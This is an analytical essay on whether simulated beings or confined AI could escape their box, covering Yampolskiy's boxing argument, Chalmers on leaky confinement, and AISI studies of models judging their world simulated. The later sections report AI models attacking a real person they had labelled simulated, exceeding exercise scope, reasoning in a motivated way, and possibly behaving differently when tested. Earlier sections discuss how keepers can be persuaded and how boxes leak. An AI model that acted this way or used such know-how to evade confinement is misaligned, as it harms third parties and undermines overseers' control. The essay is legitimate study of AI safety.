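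A supporter of the bodily view will say that Guy doesn't escape, however quickly or slowly the engineers work, because his simulated body stays in the game while his mind moves out, as in the brain transplant.

A mind might also have to change to live in the outside world. Guy is lucky, because his game imitates the world of the people who made it. Yampolskiy hopes that minds can run under quite different laws of physics, but no one knows whether ours could. Moravec thinks a human mind would fare badly in a world made entirely of software, like someone in a heavy diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, it might have to give up its simulated body, then replace one way of thinking after another, until nothing human was left. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign if it were gradual enough and each stage were psychologically continuous with the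 one before. So Guy might get out and survive, yet have almost nothing in common with the man who wanted to leave.

### The Cellticks and their programmer

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec tells a story about a population of simulated beings who get out. Yampolskiy quotes the story at length. It takes place on an enormous grid running Conway's Game of Life. A programmer called Newway fills the grid with a random pattern and lets it run. Small patterns that copy themselves appear, compete and grow more complex, and some eventually become intelligent. Moravec calls these the Cellticks.

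The Cellticks work out the rule that governs their world, realise that the world is slowly running down, and look for a way to survive. Very occasionally a cell breaks the rule, because Newway's computer is overheating and its memory makes errors. The Cellticks record these errors for a long time and find that errors in distant places are connected. From this they draw a partial map of the computer, including the program that runs their universe, and decode a little of the programmer's language. Then they arrange a vast region of cells to spell out a message on Newway's screen: "LIFE PROGRAM BY J. NEWWAY HERE. PLEASE SEND MAIL."

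Newway checks that it isn't a prank and answers. The two sides become friends, and the Cellticks eventually move out. At most stages, they depend on something that Newway does:

| What the Cellticks achieve | What Newway does |
|---|---|
| They evolve and become intelligent | Starts the program and keeps it running |
| They discover the rule of their world | Nothing further |
| They map part of the computer | Lets the machine overheat, by accident |
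| They get a message out | Happens to notice it on the screen |
| They hold a conversation | Changes the program so that typing alters the cells |
| They translate themselves into the computer's own machine language | Agrees, and runs the translated program |
| They see, hear and move around outside | Attaches cameras, microphones and a mobile platform |

The Cellticks acquire their knowledge with almost no help apart from the dirty fan filters. Their influence on the outside world begins as one line of text, which has no effect until somebody reads it. They couldn't have left without Newway's consent, so it is more accurate to say that Newway let them out. If Newway had mistaken the message for a fault and restarted the program, the Cellticks would have ceased to exist. Yampolskiy calls this an "assisted escape", and nearly all the examples he found in the literature are of this type.

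The least believable step is the one the Cellticks take by themselves. A pattern of memory errors might show which parts of their world are close together in the machine, but it is much harder to read the program and guess that some of its commands are messages to an operator. Moravec attributes this to a "heroic theoretical analysis". The Cellticks also need errors to study, and a computer that corrected its own memory would have given them none. In a LessWrong discussion of Yampolskiy's paper under its later title, *How to Escape From the Simulation*, a reader complains that nobody has considered a simulation with no input or feedback from the world that contains it. The reader adds that our world, if it is a simulation, seems to be fairly self-consistent, with no continuing interference from outside.

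Whether the Cellticks survive is another question. Once the translated version is running, Newway stops the Game of Life. Moravec writes that the Cellticks have survived the end of their universe. Someone with a bodily view would say that the originals died with the grid and that Newway is now talking to their replacements. Moravec's reading is easier to accept for Cellticks than for humans, because a moving pattern in the Game of Life never keeps the same cells for long. The simplest one, the glider, consists of five live cells, and after four steps it has the same shape one square further along the diagonal. If a Celltick can survive crossing its own world in this way, it is easier to believe that it could survive a change of machine. This doesn't help with copying, because two gliders with the same shape are still two gliders.

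In a 2008 story by Greg Egan, which Yampolskiy also quotes, simulated beings called Phites avoid the problem of copying. Their keeper gives them equipment for experiments in the outside world, planning to introduce himself before he lets them emigrate. They use it to create a small universe of their own, and they take the computers they run on with them. The same programs keep running on the same hardware, so we can say who left without a theory of personal identity. Although the keeper supplied the equipment, this is an escape rather than a release, because he didn't agree to their leaving and was hospitalized with burns.

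### How would you know that you had reached base reality?

Moravec's story ends with Newway and the Cellticks planning to search the larger universe for further exits. Their plan is sensible, since Newway's world might be a simulation too. If Chalmers is right that nobody can know they aren't simulated, that would still be true after escaping one simulation. Yampolskiy agrees that it may be impossible to tell a partial escape from a complete one, though he expects even a partial escape to provide useful information.

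It might even be difficult to confirm that you had moved outwards. Suppose you wake up in a laboratory and somebody shows you a computer that they say runs your old world. You could instead have moved inwards, into a simulation that your friends built in your old world. To test this, you could use the computer to change something, such as the weather in your home town, and ask people there whether it had rained. If it had, the laboratory would have some control over your old world, as you would expect if it were outside. But simulators who wanted to fool you could run the laboratory and the town side by side on one machine and pass your commands between them. A successful test would therefore be good evidence, but not proof, that you had moved out one level, and it would give you no evidence about how many levels were left.

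The chance that the laboratory is in base reality depends on how simulations are nested. In Thomas's two-layer arrangement, 10,000 of the 10,100 simulated worlds are in the inner layer. If all the worlds have equal populations and everyone has the same chance of getting out, about 99% of those who climb one level will arrive in another simulation. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's calculation suggests that most simulated people may be closer to base reality. If each level has a tenth of the population of the level that runs it, about 90% of simulated people are one step away. Bostrom expects deep nesting to be rare, so he would presumably also expect a short climb.

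You could never confirm by exploring that you had reached base reality. If you found a way out of the laboratory's world, you would know that it wasn't base reality, but if you searched for a thousand years and found nothing, you might still be in a simulation with no exit that you could find. Moravec, who thinks that our lives are almost certainly being replayed inside some far more powerful mind, says we have no way to tell from where we are, so "we can only wallow in the scenery".

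Whether you have escaped depends on what you were trying to escape from. If you wanted to get away from particular simulators who could pause you or edit your memory, you might have good reason to think you had succeeded, even if simulators further out could do the same to you. If you wanted to reach base reality, you might already be there and never find out.

People who stayed in the simulation would have even less evidence of an escape. Yampolskiy suggests that someone who came back with control of the simulation could convince them by winning a different lottery jackpot every week. After enough weeks, nobody would think she was just lucky, but most people would probably suspect her of cheating. Even if the wins convinced them that she could influence the simulation, she might have learned to do that without leaving it.

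## Does the difficulty of confining AI show that we could get out?

Nobody has ever found a way out of our world, but Yampolskiy thinks there should be one if we are simulated. He bases this on research into confining AI, known as AI boxing, and on the premise that no box will hold a superintelligent AI forever. A superintelligent AI is one far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. If we live in a simulation, our world is another box around any AI we build. A superintelligent AI should therefore eventually get out of our world, and Yampolskiy thinks it could take us with it.

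He also argues that if we can't leave a simulation even with an AI's help, then at least one box can hold an AI, which should encourage anyone who hopes to confine one. He calls this an important theoretical result for AI safety.

### Every box, some boxes or one box

Written out in full, the first direction of the argument goes like this:

1. For every box, if a superintelligent AI is inside it, there is some time at which the AI gets out.
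2. If we are simulated, our world is a box, and every AI that we build is inside it.
3. So if we are simulated and build a superintelligent AI, there is some time at which it gets out of our world.
4. An AI that can get out of our world can bring us along.
5. So if we are simulated and build a superintelligent AI, we can get out.

Steps 1 and 2 do imply step 3. But step 1 has to cover every box that anyone could build, including boxes that simulators have built in a universe with laws we know nothing about. The evidence comes from thinking about boxes that people like us might build, and that supports only a weaker premise. How much follows depends on which premise you accept:

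| Premise | What it implies about our simulation | What you could infer if we were simulated and could never leave |
|---|---|---|
| No box of any kind holds a superintelligent AI for ever | An AI would get out of it | The premise is false, so at least one box holds |
| No box that we can build holds one for ever | Nothing, because we didn't build it | Nothing about the boxes that we can build |
| Some boxes fail to hold one | Nothing, because ours may not be among them | Nothing about the boxes that fail |

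Yampolskiy seems to notice the problem. He grants that people might escape a particular simulation even if escape is impossible in general. This is sensible, but it gives up step 1 because it allows for simulations that nobody can escape.

Step 4 is also doubtful. An AI that found a way out for programs like itself might not know how to move a human mind out, or might have no interest in doing so. Yampolskiy says only that such an AI "can" help us.

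The reverse argument is valid but limited. If we are simulated and no superintelligent AI in our world could ever get out, then our world is a secure box, so such a box is possible. It doesn't follow that humans can build one. The Sun, for example, is a fusion reactor that can run steadily for billions of years, but engineers can't copy it because its enormous weight holds it together. Yampolskiy hopes we might work out how the simulators secured their box and use the same methods on AI. But we would have to study the box from inside, and anyone who understood its security that well might be close to finding a way out.

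The result also seems hard to use. You would have to know that we are simulated, because if we are in base reality, there is no simulation to leave, and our staying here would not be evidence about whether an AI can be confined. You would also have to know that we could never leave, and even a thousand years of failed attempts would show only that nobody had managed it yet.

Yampolskiy heads this part of his paper with the claim that AI boxing "XOR" escaping from the simulation must be possible. In logic, XOR means that exactly one of two things is true. At best, his argument could show that at least one is true. Both could be true, because our simulators might have been careless while we were careful, so that we could escape their simulation but an AI couldn't escape our box.

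### A proof about every program

One argument for the premise is mathematical. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) defines containment as a strategy that stops an AI from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. A keeper following this strategy would need a checker that takes any program and its input and works out whether running the program would do harm.

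No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would cause harm. For any program T, we can write a second program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The second program is harmful only if T finishes, so a checker that was always right about it could also be used to determine whether T finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

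Running the program in isolation and waiting wouldn't be enough. In 2010 Pavel Kropitz found a machine with only six working states that stops, but only after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. A keeper who gave up after a trillion years would wrongly conclude that it never stops.

The proof is correct, but it only rules out a checker that works for every program. Particular programs may still be checkable, and keepers can choose which programs to run, so they don't need to be able to judge all of them. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that there is no general test for whether an arbitrary AI meets a given standard of behaviour. But they point out that you can build any number of AI systems from a finite set of operations that you have proved meet the standard. They would also require every system to stop after a finite number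 of steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that formal proofs of this kind work only for very restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent AI would have to deal with the whole state of the world. They may be right that an AI simple enough to check would be too weak to be very useful, but that is an engineering judgement that the theorem doesn't establish. Yampolskiy himself notes in an earlier survey, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

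The theorem is also about a keeper who wants the AI to act whenever it is safe. A keeper who lets nothing out doesn't need to predict what the program would do. The proof itself relies on such a box. It assumes that T, cut off from the outside world, can run for any length of time without harming anyone. So the theorem shows that no method can get all the benefits and none of the harm from every possible program. It doesn't show that every box can be escaped, and simulators who wanted nothing from us could ignore it.

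### A world that nobody watches

In 2010 Chalmers imagined confining AI systems to a "leakproof" simulated world, whose laws allow nothing inside to affect anything outside. If nobody ever looked at it, its inhabitants couldn't influence anyone, however intelligent they were, but there would be no point in running it. As soon as the keepers look, information comes out, and what the inhabitants do can change what the keepers believe and how they act. *On Controllability of AI* quotes Chalmers's conclusion that a truly leakproof world "is impossible, or at least pointless".

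Information that reaches the inhabitants matters too. An inhabitant can try to influence an audience only if she has some idea that there is one, and she will do it better if she knows what her audience is like. Chalmers therefore recommends that keepers avoid talking to the inhabitants, giving them information about the outside, or designing the world with oddities that suggest somebody made it. He doubts that this would work for long against a mind far beyond ours, which might find clues the keepers didn't know they had left.

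Suppose that we are the ones confined. If simulators are watching us, we already affect them. If a historian outside the simulation watches our Battle of Waterloo and rewrites a chapter of her book, the simulated Napoleon has helped to change that book. But he hasn't escaped, and he can't use this influence, because he doesn't know the historian exists and can't tell which of his actions interest her.

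The channel might also carry very little information. If the simulators ran our century a thousand times and recorded only whether there was a nuclear war before 2100, each run would send out a single yes or no. The people inside would determine the answer, but they couldn't use it to ask for help. Even if they all knew about the experiment and agreed to start a nuclear war as a signal, the simulators would count it as one more war.

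In *The Singularity*, a later reply to his critics, Chalmers answers the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who had suggested that our creators would probably destroy us before we could threaten them. Chalmers thinks simulators could make unobserved simulations safe enough that destroying us would be unnecessary, since the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody is watching. He says that most simulations are probably not observed at all, because he expects superintelligent beings to run millions of universes at once, leave them going overnight and collect statistics at the end.

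If the simulators looked only at statistics from the finished run, our world would be more likely to continue but harder to leave. The statistics would make the simulation useful, unlike a completely sealed world, but nobody would notice a message from us until our world had stopped. If what the simulators found made them want to let us out, they would first have to restart us from a saved copy.

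To be leakproof, a simulation must have no observers and no connection of any kind to the outside. Yampolskiy quotes an anonymous story from 2014 in which the simulators ignore the people they have made but have left the computer connected to a network. The people discover the connection and escape through it.

In the online discussion of *How to Escape From the Simulation*, one reader saw no sign of outside interference in our world and contrasted it with the boxes people expect to use for AI, which are very leaky because we want useful results from them. This contrast is a good reason not to treat the failure of leaky boxes as evidence about our world. The comment gives weaker support to the claim that nothing gets out of our world, because observers who watched without interfering would leave no trace here.

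### Smarter or less smart than the keepers

Wood notices that people usually expect a superintelligent AI to escape human confinement, but expect humans to fail to escape from a simulation. He asks whether there is a good reason for this difference, and suggests that it comes from assuming that the AI is smarter than its keepers and that we are less smart than ours.

Calum Chace, a writer who hosts a podcast with Wood, thinks this probably means the parallel doesn't hold. Yampolskiy also allows that a higher intelligence might be able to confine a lower one but not the other way round.

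If the more intelligent side generally wins, Yampolskiy's argument for escape has a problem. The reason to expect a superintelligent AI to escape our confinement would then also be a reason to expect us to stay in the simulation, provided the simulators are more intelligent than we are. In that case, each new demonstration that prisoners can defeat less intelligent keepers would make our own escape look less likely.

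In a 2008 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Yampolskiy quotes, humans do get out. Yudkowsky made this believable by reversing the usual assumption and putting humans in the position that people usually give to the AI. The aliens who run the simulation are so dim that their Einsteins might only match our undergraduates, and so slow that half a billion years pass for humanity during three of their days.

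Real simulators might be slow in this way even if they were very intelligent. On Bostrom's figures, a planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in a tiny fraction of a second. If the simulators thought at our speed, the whole run would be over before they could react to anything we did. But they could include a program that paused the simulation when it detected anything unusual.

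Wood hopes that our disadvantage is temporary, because we might build an AI smart enough to find a way out for us. Yampolskiy suggests the same, and thinks it especially promising if the simulators have secured the simulation only against inhabitants of human intelligence. But he admits that they may have expected us to develop advanced AI and prepared for it. This seems likely in an ancestor simulation. The simulators would be posthumans rerunning a history like their own, so they would have a good idea of when people at our stage invent such machines.

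Like the human keepers of a confined AI, the simulators would also have the physical advantage of running the box on their computer. They could slow down any superintelligent AI we built until it was no match for them, and no one in our world would notice.

Relying on an AI for help is also odd. Yampolskiy's premise is frightening mainly because a superintelligent AI outside its box might do us great harm. To benefit from its plan for leaving the simulation, we would have to let its advice out of the smaller box we had built around it, and act on it. Wood says the outcome might depend on whether we were still trying to confine AI as a tool or had learned to collaborate with it. As a precaution, Yampolskiy says we should ask the AI for very strong evidence that we aren't already in base reality before telling it to break us out.

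### What each prisoner knows

An AI that has learned from human writing knows a lot about the people confining it. If we live in a simulation, we have no comparable knowledge of whoever runs it. Yampolskiy points out that we don't know how their society works, probably don't know their language, and have no device for contacting them. He also thinks it would be considerably easier to break into a simulation than out of one, because people outside have knowledge and resources that the inhabitants lack.

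We might know a little more about our simulators if we lived in an ancestor simulation, because they would have descended from people like us and might still care about some of the same things. But we would be guessing how thousands or millions of years had changed them, whereas an AI can read what its keepers have written recently.

An AI may also find it easier than we would to recognise that it is in an artificial world. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI could distinguish the real world from an artificial one in several ways. Games and test environments are usually much smaller than the AI, and the laws of *Minecraft*, for example, could not plausibly have produced one. The real world contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run, as well as evolved primates who could have built it.

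By these standards, our world looks like base reality. It is enormous, contains plenty of matter for making computers, and has a fossil record that helps explain how we got here. But a good ancestor simulation would look the same, so the clues that would help an AI recognise a crude box would not help us detect a well-made simulation. We might be wrong to think we are unconfined, and we would have no obvious place to start looking for the simulation's limits.

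Even if we found a flaw, we might not understand it. Yampolskiy discusses *Super Mario World*, a video game that players have reprogrammed using only ordinary controllers. They wrote new code into the machine's memory and installed a different game by moving Mario in exactly the right way. Yampolskiy infers that a sufficiently intelligent Mario could have discovered the trick, provided his movements affected the same memory.

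That may be true, but Mario would have had a much harder job than the players, who could learn how the console worked from outside the game. Many of the steps fail if Mario is a single pixel out of place, so he couldn't have expected to find them by wandering around. Yampolskiy also mentions researchers who studied an old Atari games machine using standard scientific methods. They learned very little about how it worked, even though they knew it was a machine and could examine it from outside.

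One of the proposals he collects is meant to work around our ignorance. We would build a simulated replica of our universe, put an AI inside, watch how it escaped, and do the same ourselves. But the AI would be escaping from a program we wrote, running on our computer, and it might succeed because of a mistake that we made and the simulators didn't. Step 1 has the same problem, since watching one box fail doesn't show us how to get out of another.

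### One success against endless failures

The keepers of a confined AI and the keepers of a simulated world can both pause the system, change what is in it or restore an earlier copy. The inhabitants might still have an advantage, because they have to succeed only once, while the keepers have to defeat every attempt to escape. Chace mentions this advantage, which makes Yampolskiy optimistic in the long run.

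If each attempt to escape had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. With enough attempts, success would be practically certain, provided the chance doesn't shrink towards zero. But if the box has no flaw that the inhabitants can exploit, their chance of escaping is zero however many times they try.

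The chance might also fall because the keepers learn from each attempt. Suppose the first has a chance of 1/4, the second 1/9, the third 1/16, and so on. The chance that they all fail is then

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ...

This product approaches 1/2 but never falls below it. However long the inhabitants kept trying, they would be more likely than not to remain inside. So even if every attempt had some chance of success, eventual escape wouldn't be guaranteed.

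Chace adds that the simulators might rewind our universe if they saw us trying to escape. Rewinding would erase a discovery that had stayed inside the simulation, but it would work less well once something had got out. If a simulator had read a message from us and felt sorry for us, restoring an old copy of our world wouldn't make her forget it. Similarly, people confining an AI can restore it to an earlier state, but that doesn't undo whatever it has already persuaded them to do.

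The words "for ever" also make Yampolskiy's premise less helpful than it sounds. An ancestor simulation might run for a hundred simulated years and then stop. If its inhabitants needed ten thousand years to find a way out, they would never leave, even though the box wouldn't have held them for ever.

### Why would anyone keep us in?

People who confine a powerful AI want to learn from it or use it, and they fear what it might do if it escaped. Simulators may not fear us, so how hard our world is to leave might depend on why they made it. Yampolskiy expects a simulation built as a prison, or for testing dangerous minds, to have several layers of security. He thinks one made for entertainment would have much less security and be easier to leave. Our world might even be an escape game, made to find out who can solve the puzzle.

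*A testable framework for AI alignment* suggests that the simulators may be preparing us for work outside the simulation. That would give them a reason to bring some of us out. But they would choose whom to bring out and when, so this would hardly be an escape.

Historians running a simulation would have little reason to take anyone out of it, though they might not mind if we talked about leaving. As Slate Star Codex's *Don’t Fear The Simulators* (2019) points out, a simulation that copied everything about a civilisation except its thoughts about simulations would be a poor copy. The simulators have probably wondered whether their own world is simulated, so they are unlikely to panic when a civilisation they simulate wonders the same thing.

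A wholly simulated person might have no way out even if the simulators weren't worried about her escaping and had never tried to keep her in. Similarly, nobody designs a chess program to stop a bishop from leaving the board. The bishop stays there because the program has no rule for moving it anywhere else.

### What the comparison teaches keepers

The comparison is more useful to somebody building a box than to somebody trying to get out of one. It shows that a box's security depends on the people who read its output as well as on its walls. A simulation with perfect physical laws could still fail if its keeper believed a message and acted on it. Every useful result also gives the inhabitant a chance to influence somebody outside. A keeper can reduce this danger by asking for less, such as a yes or no instead of a detailed plan, but the box is then less useful.

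Whether confinement works also depends on how intelligent the confined system is and how long it has to be held. Chalmers thinks it is almost certainly impossible to confine a mind as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse. But he recommends developing AI in simulated worlds, because confinement could work for a while with systems only somewhat more intelligent than humans. During that time, developers could find out what the systems were like before deciding whether to give them more access.

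In *The Singularity*, Chalmers takes Yampolskiy to think that we should never release a confined AI, even if we have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers disagrees, because he expects that somebody will eventually produce an unconfined AI anyway, and he would prefer the first one to be an AI that its keepers had already found to be benign. In his view, confinement that lasted only a few years could still serve its purpose.

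## How do AI systems judge whether their own world is simulated?

Developers already do something like what Chalmers recommends by testing AI systems in artificial environments before trusting them in real ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can hack by putting them in simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. Whether its world is simulated is a practical question for a model in a cyber range, and the people who built the range can check the model's answer.

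A model's judgment about whether its world is simulated may affect what it does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models are starting to reliably show *situational awareness*, the ability to use information about themselves or their circumstances. This ability allows them to behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. *Simulation awareness* is a narrower term for a model's stated belief or suspicion that its surroundings are simulated. It can appear in an answer or in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

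In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful action against a real person whom it called simulated. The person refused to go along with it, and AISI has found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026) describes AISI's attempt to find out how the model reached this judgement and how much it influenced the model's actions.

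### Replaying the decision

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues produced summaries of this kind from just before key moments in the original run. They removed wording that called real people "personas", because it would have given the model its conclusion. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the person's account was much older than the exercise and that the plan would affect real people.

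In some runs, the model resumed the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. In others, the investigators stopped it and asked directly whether the person was real, or whether continuing would harm anyone real. Because these runs were separate, the question could not influence the model doing the task. Another program made up the results of the model's commands and had no internet access, so the replays put nobody at risk.

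Once Mythos 5 had about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that continuing would be harmful and outside the limits of the exercise. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs. When the investigators added a section with an instruction in capital letters not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where, when asked, they answered that a real person would be harmed. The seventh, a newer Anthropic model called Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the investigators asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

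The gap doesn't prove that a model had the harm in mind while it acted, because a direct question draws attention to something the model may never consider during a task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it continued contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many runs, then, the model continued without raising a concern about real people, rather than raising one and dismissing it.

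### Reasons that all pointed one way

When Mythos 5 did defend the view that the person was simulated, it often did so badly. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of justification that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often models gave them. All 15 favoured "simulated". These are some of them:

| Supposed sign of a simulation | Share of responses | Why it isn't one |
|---|---|---|
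| The person's project contained a file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human programmers use one |
| The exercise must be solvable | 34% | This assumes that the person was part of the exercise |
| A real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider | 17% | This makes the same assumption |
| The date was 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |
| Independent sources agreed with one another | 1% | Real sources usually agree |

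The one-sidedness of the list is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the person was real. A model arguing that the person was real had many good reasons to choose from, while a model arguing otherwise could hardly avoid arguing badly.

The way Mythos 5's answers changed over time is a better sign of bias. The further it went with its attack in the replays, the more often it answered that the person was simulated, and the more invalid reasons it gave. The investigators had another model, Claude Opus 5, review what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 of these runs. It judged that the new evidence counted against any link between the person and the exercise in 18 runs, neither way in six, and in favour of a link in one. So Mythos 5 became surer of its conclusion while the evidence for it got worse. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favours models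 that reach whatever conclusion allows them to finish a task, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data.

The rarest reason in the table is also the most obvious mistake, because agreement and disagreement between records can't both be evidence of a simulation. Suppose you think your surroundings are equally likely to be real or simulated. You expect independent records to agree 90% of the time in the real world, but only 60% of the time in a simulation, because its builders make errors. If the records agree, your credence that you are in a simulation should fall from 0.5 to 0.4. If they disagree, it should rise to 0.8. Agreement could count in favour of a simulation only if simulated records agreed more often than real ones, as witnesses' stories do when they have rehearsed together. Disagreement would then count in favour of the real world.

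Anthropic had found a similar pattern in separate incidents of its own, which it assessed that September. In those tests, the models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 what the original had seen, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly labelled new evidence as real at only 1% of its steps.

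This comparison is a little unfair, because the fresh copies didn't have the instructions and so had less reason to expect a simulation. A model that starts out nearly certain can reasonably discount one sign that it is wrong, but several signs together can outweigh its initial certainty. If the odds are 99 to 1 that everything is simulated, and each new sign is twice as likely in the real world, then seven independent signs bring the odds to 99 to 128, making the world more likely real than simulated. The signs may not be fully independent, since builders who can fake one can probably fake others. Even so, explaining them away one at a time ignores how many there are.

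Another of Anthropic's models did spend a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped attacking in only 5.5% of runs.

### When the answer was right

AISI also tested eight models in 100 scenarios that really were simulated. Each scenario gave the model a hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed, and the investigators recorded whether it attacked outsiders. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 24% of runs, and the other six models each did so in under 10%.

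Astra was right, since another AI model was making up the results as it went along. Some of its reasons were good. An earlier report on the same model, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), describes how it found a real programming error in a simulated web page. But it also miscounted a string of 64 characters as 63, and took the supposedly missing character as a sign that the string was synthetic.

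Because the scenarios were simulated, they can't show what Astra would do to a real person. Astra may have behaved as it did because it had worked out that nobody was there, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays. The replays of Mythos 5 have the same limitation to a lesser degree, because no real person was at risk in those either. When Mythos 5 called the person in a replay simulated, it was wrong about the case the replay copied but right that nobody could get hurt. However, it hadn't recognised the set-up, since it considered whether its command results were simulated in only 9% of these runs.

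Recognising a simulation doesn't seem to be the main cause of harmful behaviour either. Mythos 5 rarely called its results fabricated, yet it reached the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of the 100-scenario runs, compared with 32% for Astra. The investigators also acknowledge that they studied only hacking exercises and relied heavily on what models wrote about themselves, which may not be accurate.

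A model may suspect that somebody is testing its conduct as well as its skill, which complicates the results for the newest models. The more recent Anthropic models voiced this suspicion much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs, and they also did far less harm. AISI can't tell whether they are better behaved or just better at noticing when somebody is checking.

A developer who reads "this is a simulation" in a model's reasoning also has to ask how often models write that when it is false. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI, which found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. That is a small share, but real use can vastly outnumber tests. Suppose that one run in a thousand is simulated, and that a model calls its world simulated in 89% of simulated runs and 0.76% of real ones. In a million runs, it would make the statement correctly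 890 times and wrongly about 7,600 times. Only about one such statement in ten would be true. (The two rates come from different settings, so this is only an illustration.)

### What a high credence permits

A model in a hacking exercise can reasonably think that it is probably in a simulation, because most such exercises are simulated and the instructions may even confirm it. If 95 out of every 100 situations like this one were tests, and the model had no further evidence, then by the reasoning behind Bostrom's indifference principle it should be 95% confident that it is being tested.

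That credence doesn't settle what the model should do. At one point in the incident, Mythos 5 said it wouldn't take a certain step if its target were real. Anthropic's investigators replayed that moment and asked how likely the target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it replied that on reflection the probability was 1% to 2% or less.

Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth 1 unit of value and that harming a real outsider is as bad as losing 1,000. If there is a 5% chance that the target is real, the expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, against a gain of at most 1. At 1%, the expected harm is still 10 units. Lowering the estimate made the answer sound better, but on these numbers it should not have changed the decision. The gain would outweigh the expected harm only if the chance that the target was real were below 0.1%, so the model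 would have to be more than 99.9% confident that it was in a simulation.

This calculation favors the model by assuming that a successful attack on an outsider has some value if everything is simulated. But the people who set an exercise gain little from a solution that breaks its rules, and stopping to ask them has almost no downside. The risk also grows with repetition. If the model accepted a 5% chance of harming a real person in each of 10,000 tests, and its estimates were accurate, it would harm about 500 people.

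A model can often avoid having to decide what is real by checking what it has permission to do. Souly and colleagues make this point about Astra, which broke the limits of its exercise whether or not the targets existed. Astra often wrote that it should treat its effects as real despite its doubts, then sometimes attacked anyway. Clearer limits helped much more. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, adding one sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope reduced full attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

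Anthropic found something similar with Claude Opus 4.7. The model had written that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still interacted with the company's system about two thirds of the time. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read data. A direct message from the operator reduced it to zero.

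### Could the same doubt restrain an AI?

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might behave better if it suspected it was simulated. If an AI with modest goals thought there was a substantial chance that it was in a simulation, it might do whatever it expected its simulators to reward. He called this "anthropic capture".

An example shows why the AI's goals have to be modest. Suppose an AI wants only to keep a small research project going, which is worth 1 unit to it. It puts the probability that it is simulated at 0.9, and it expects the simulators to grant its wish if it cooperates and shut it down if it tries to seize power. If its world is real, cooperating gives it an even chance of keeping the project, and seizing power guarantees it. Cooperation is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and seizing power is worth 0.1. But an AI that valued control of the real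 world at a million units would expect 100,000 from seizing power, which is more than any modest reward from the simulators could match.

In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, the AI engineer Josef Habdank sets out a worldview for AI systems that he calls Simulation Theology. In this worldview, a simulator runs our universe to train human minds for work outside it. The training data comes from freely lived and varied human lives, not from the lives of AIs, so an AI would gain nothing by taking humanity's place. If an AI destroyed or enslaved humanity, the simulation would lose its value, and the simulator would have reason to shut it down, which would end the AI too. The simulator also sees everything, so the AI can never act unobserved.

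Habdank doesn't claim that any of this is true. He wants developers to present it to an AI as a hypothesis that nobody can currently confirm or rule out. He argues that even moderate credence could deter a harmful plan, provided that

pqL > G.

Here p is the AI's credence in Simulation Theology, q is the probability that the plan would make the simulator intervene or end the simulation, L is the value the AI places on the simulation continuing, and G is what it expects to gain from the plan. If p is 0.1, q is 0.01 and L is 10,000, the expected loss, pqL, is 10, so the AI should reject a plan that would gain it 5. If its credence fell to 0.01, the expected loss would be 1, and the plan would look worthwhile.

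Much depends on q. Habdank replies that an AI can't estimate q, because it can't see how much harm the simulator will tolerate, and so it should do no harm. But an AI can learn from history that people have harmed one another billions of times and the world is still here. If that led the AI to set q at one in a billion for one more ordinary wrong, the left side in the example would be a millionth. The threat might still deter it from wiping out humanity, but would hardly deter it from wronging one person, as Mythos 5 did. Habdank intends deterrence only as a backstop, and hopes that the AI will come to share the purpose of protecting human lives.

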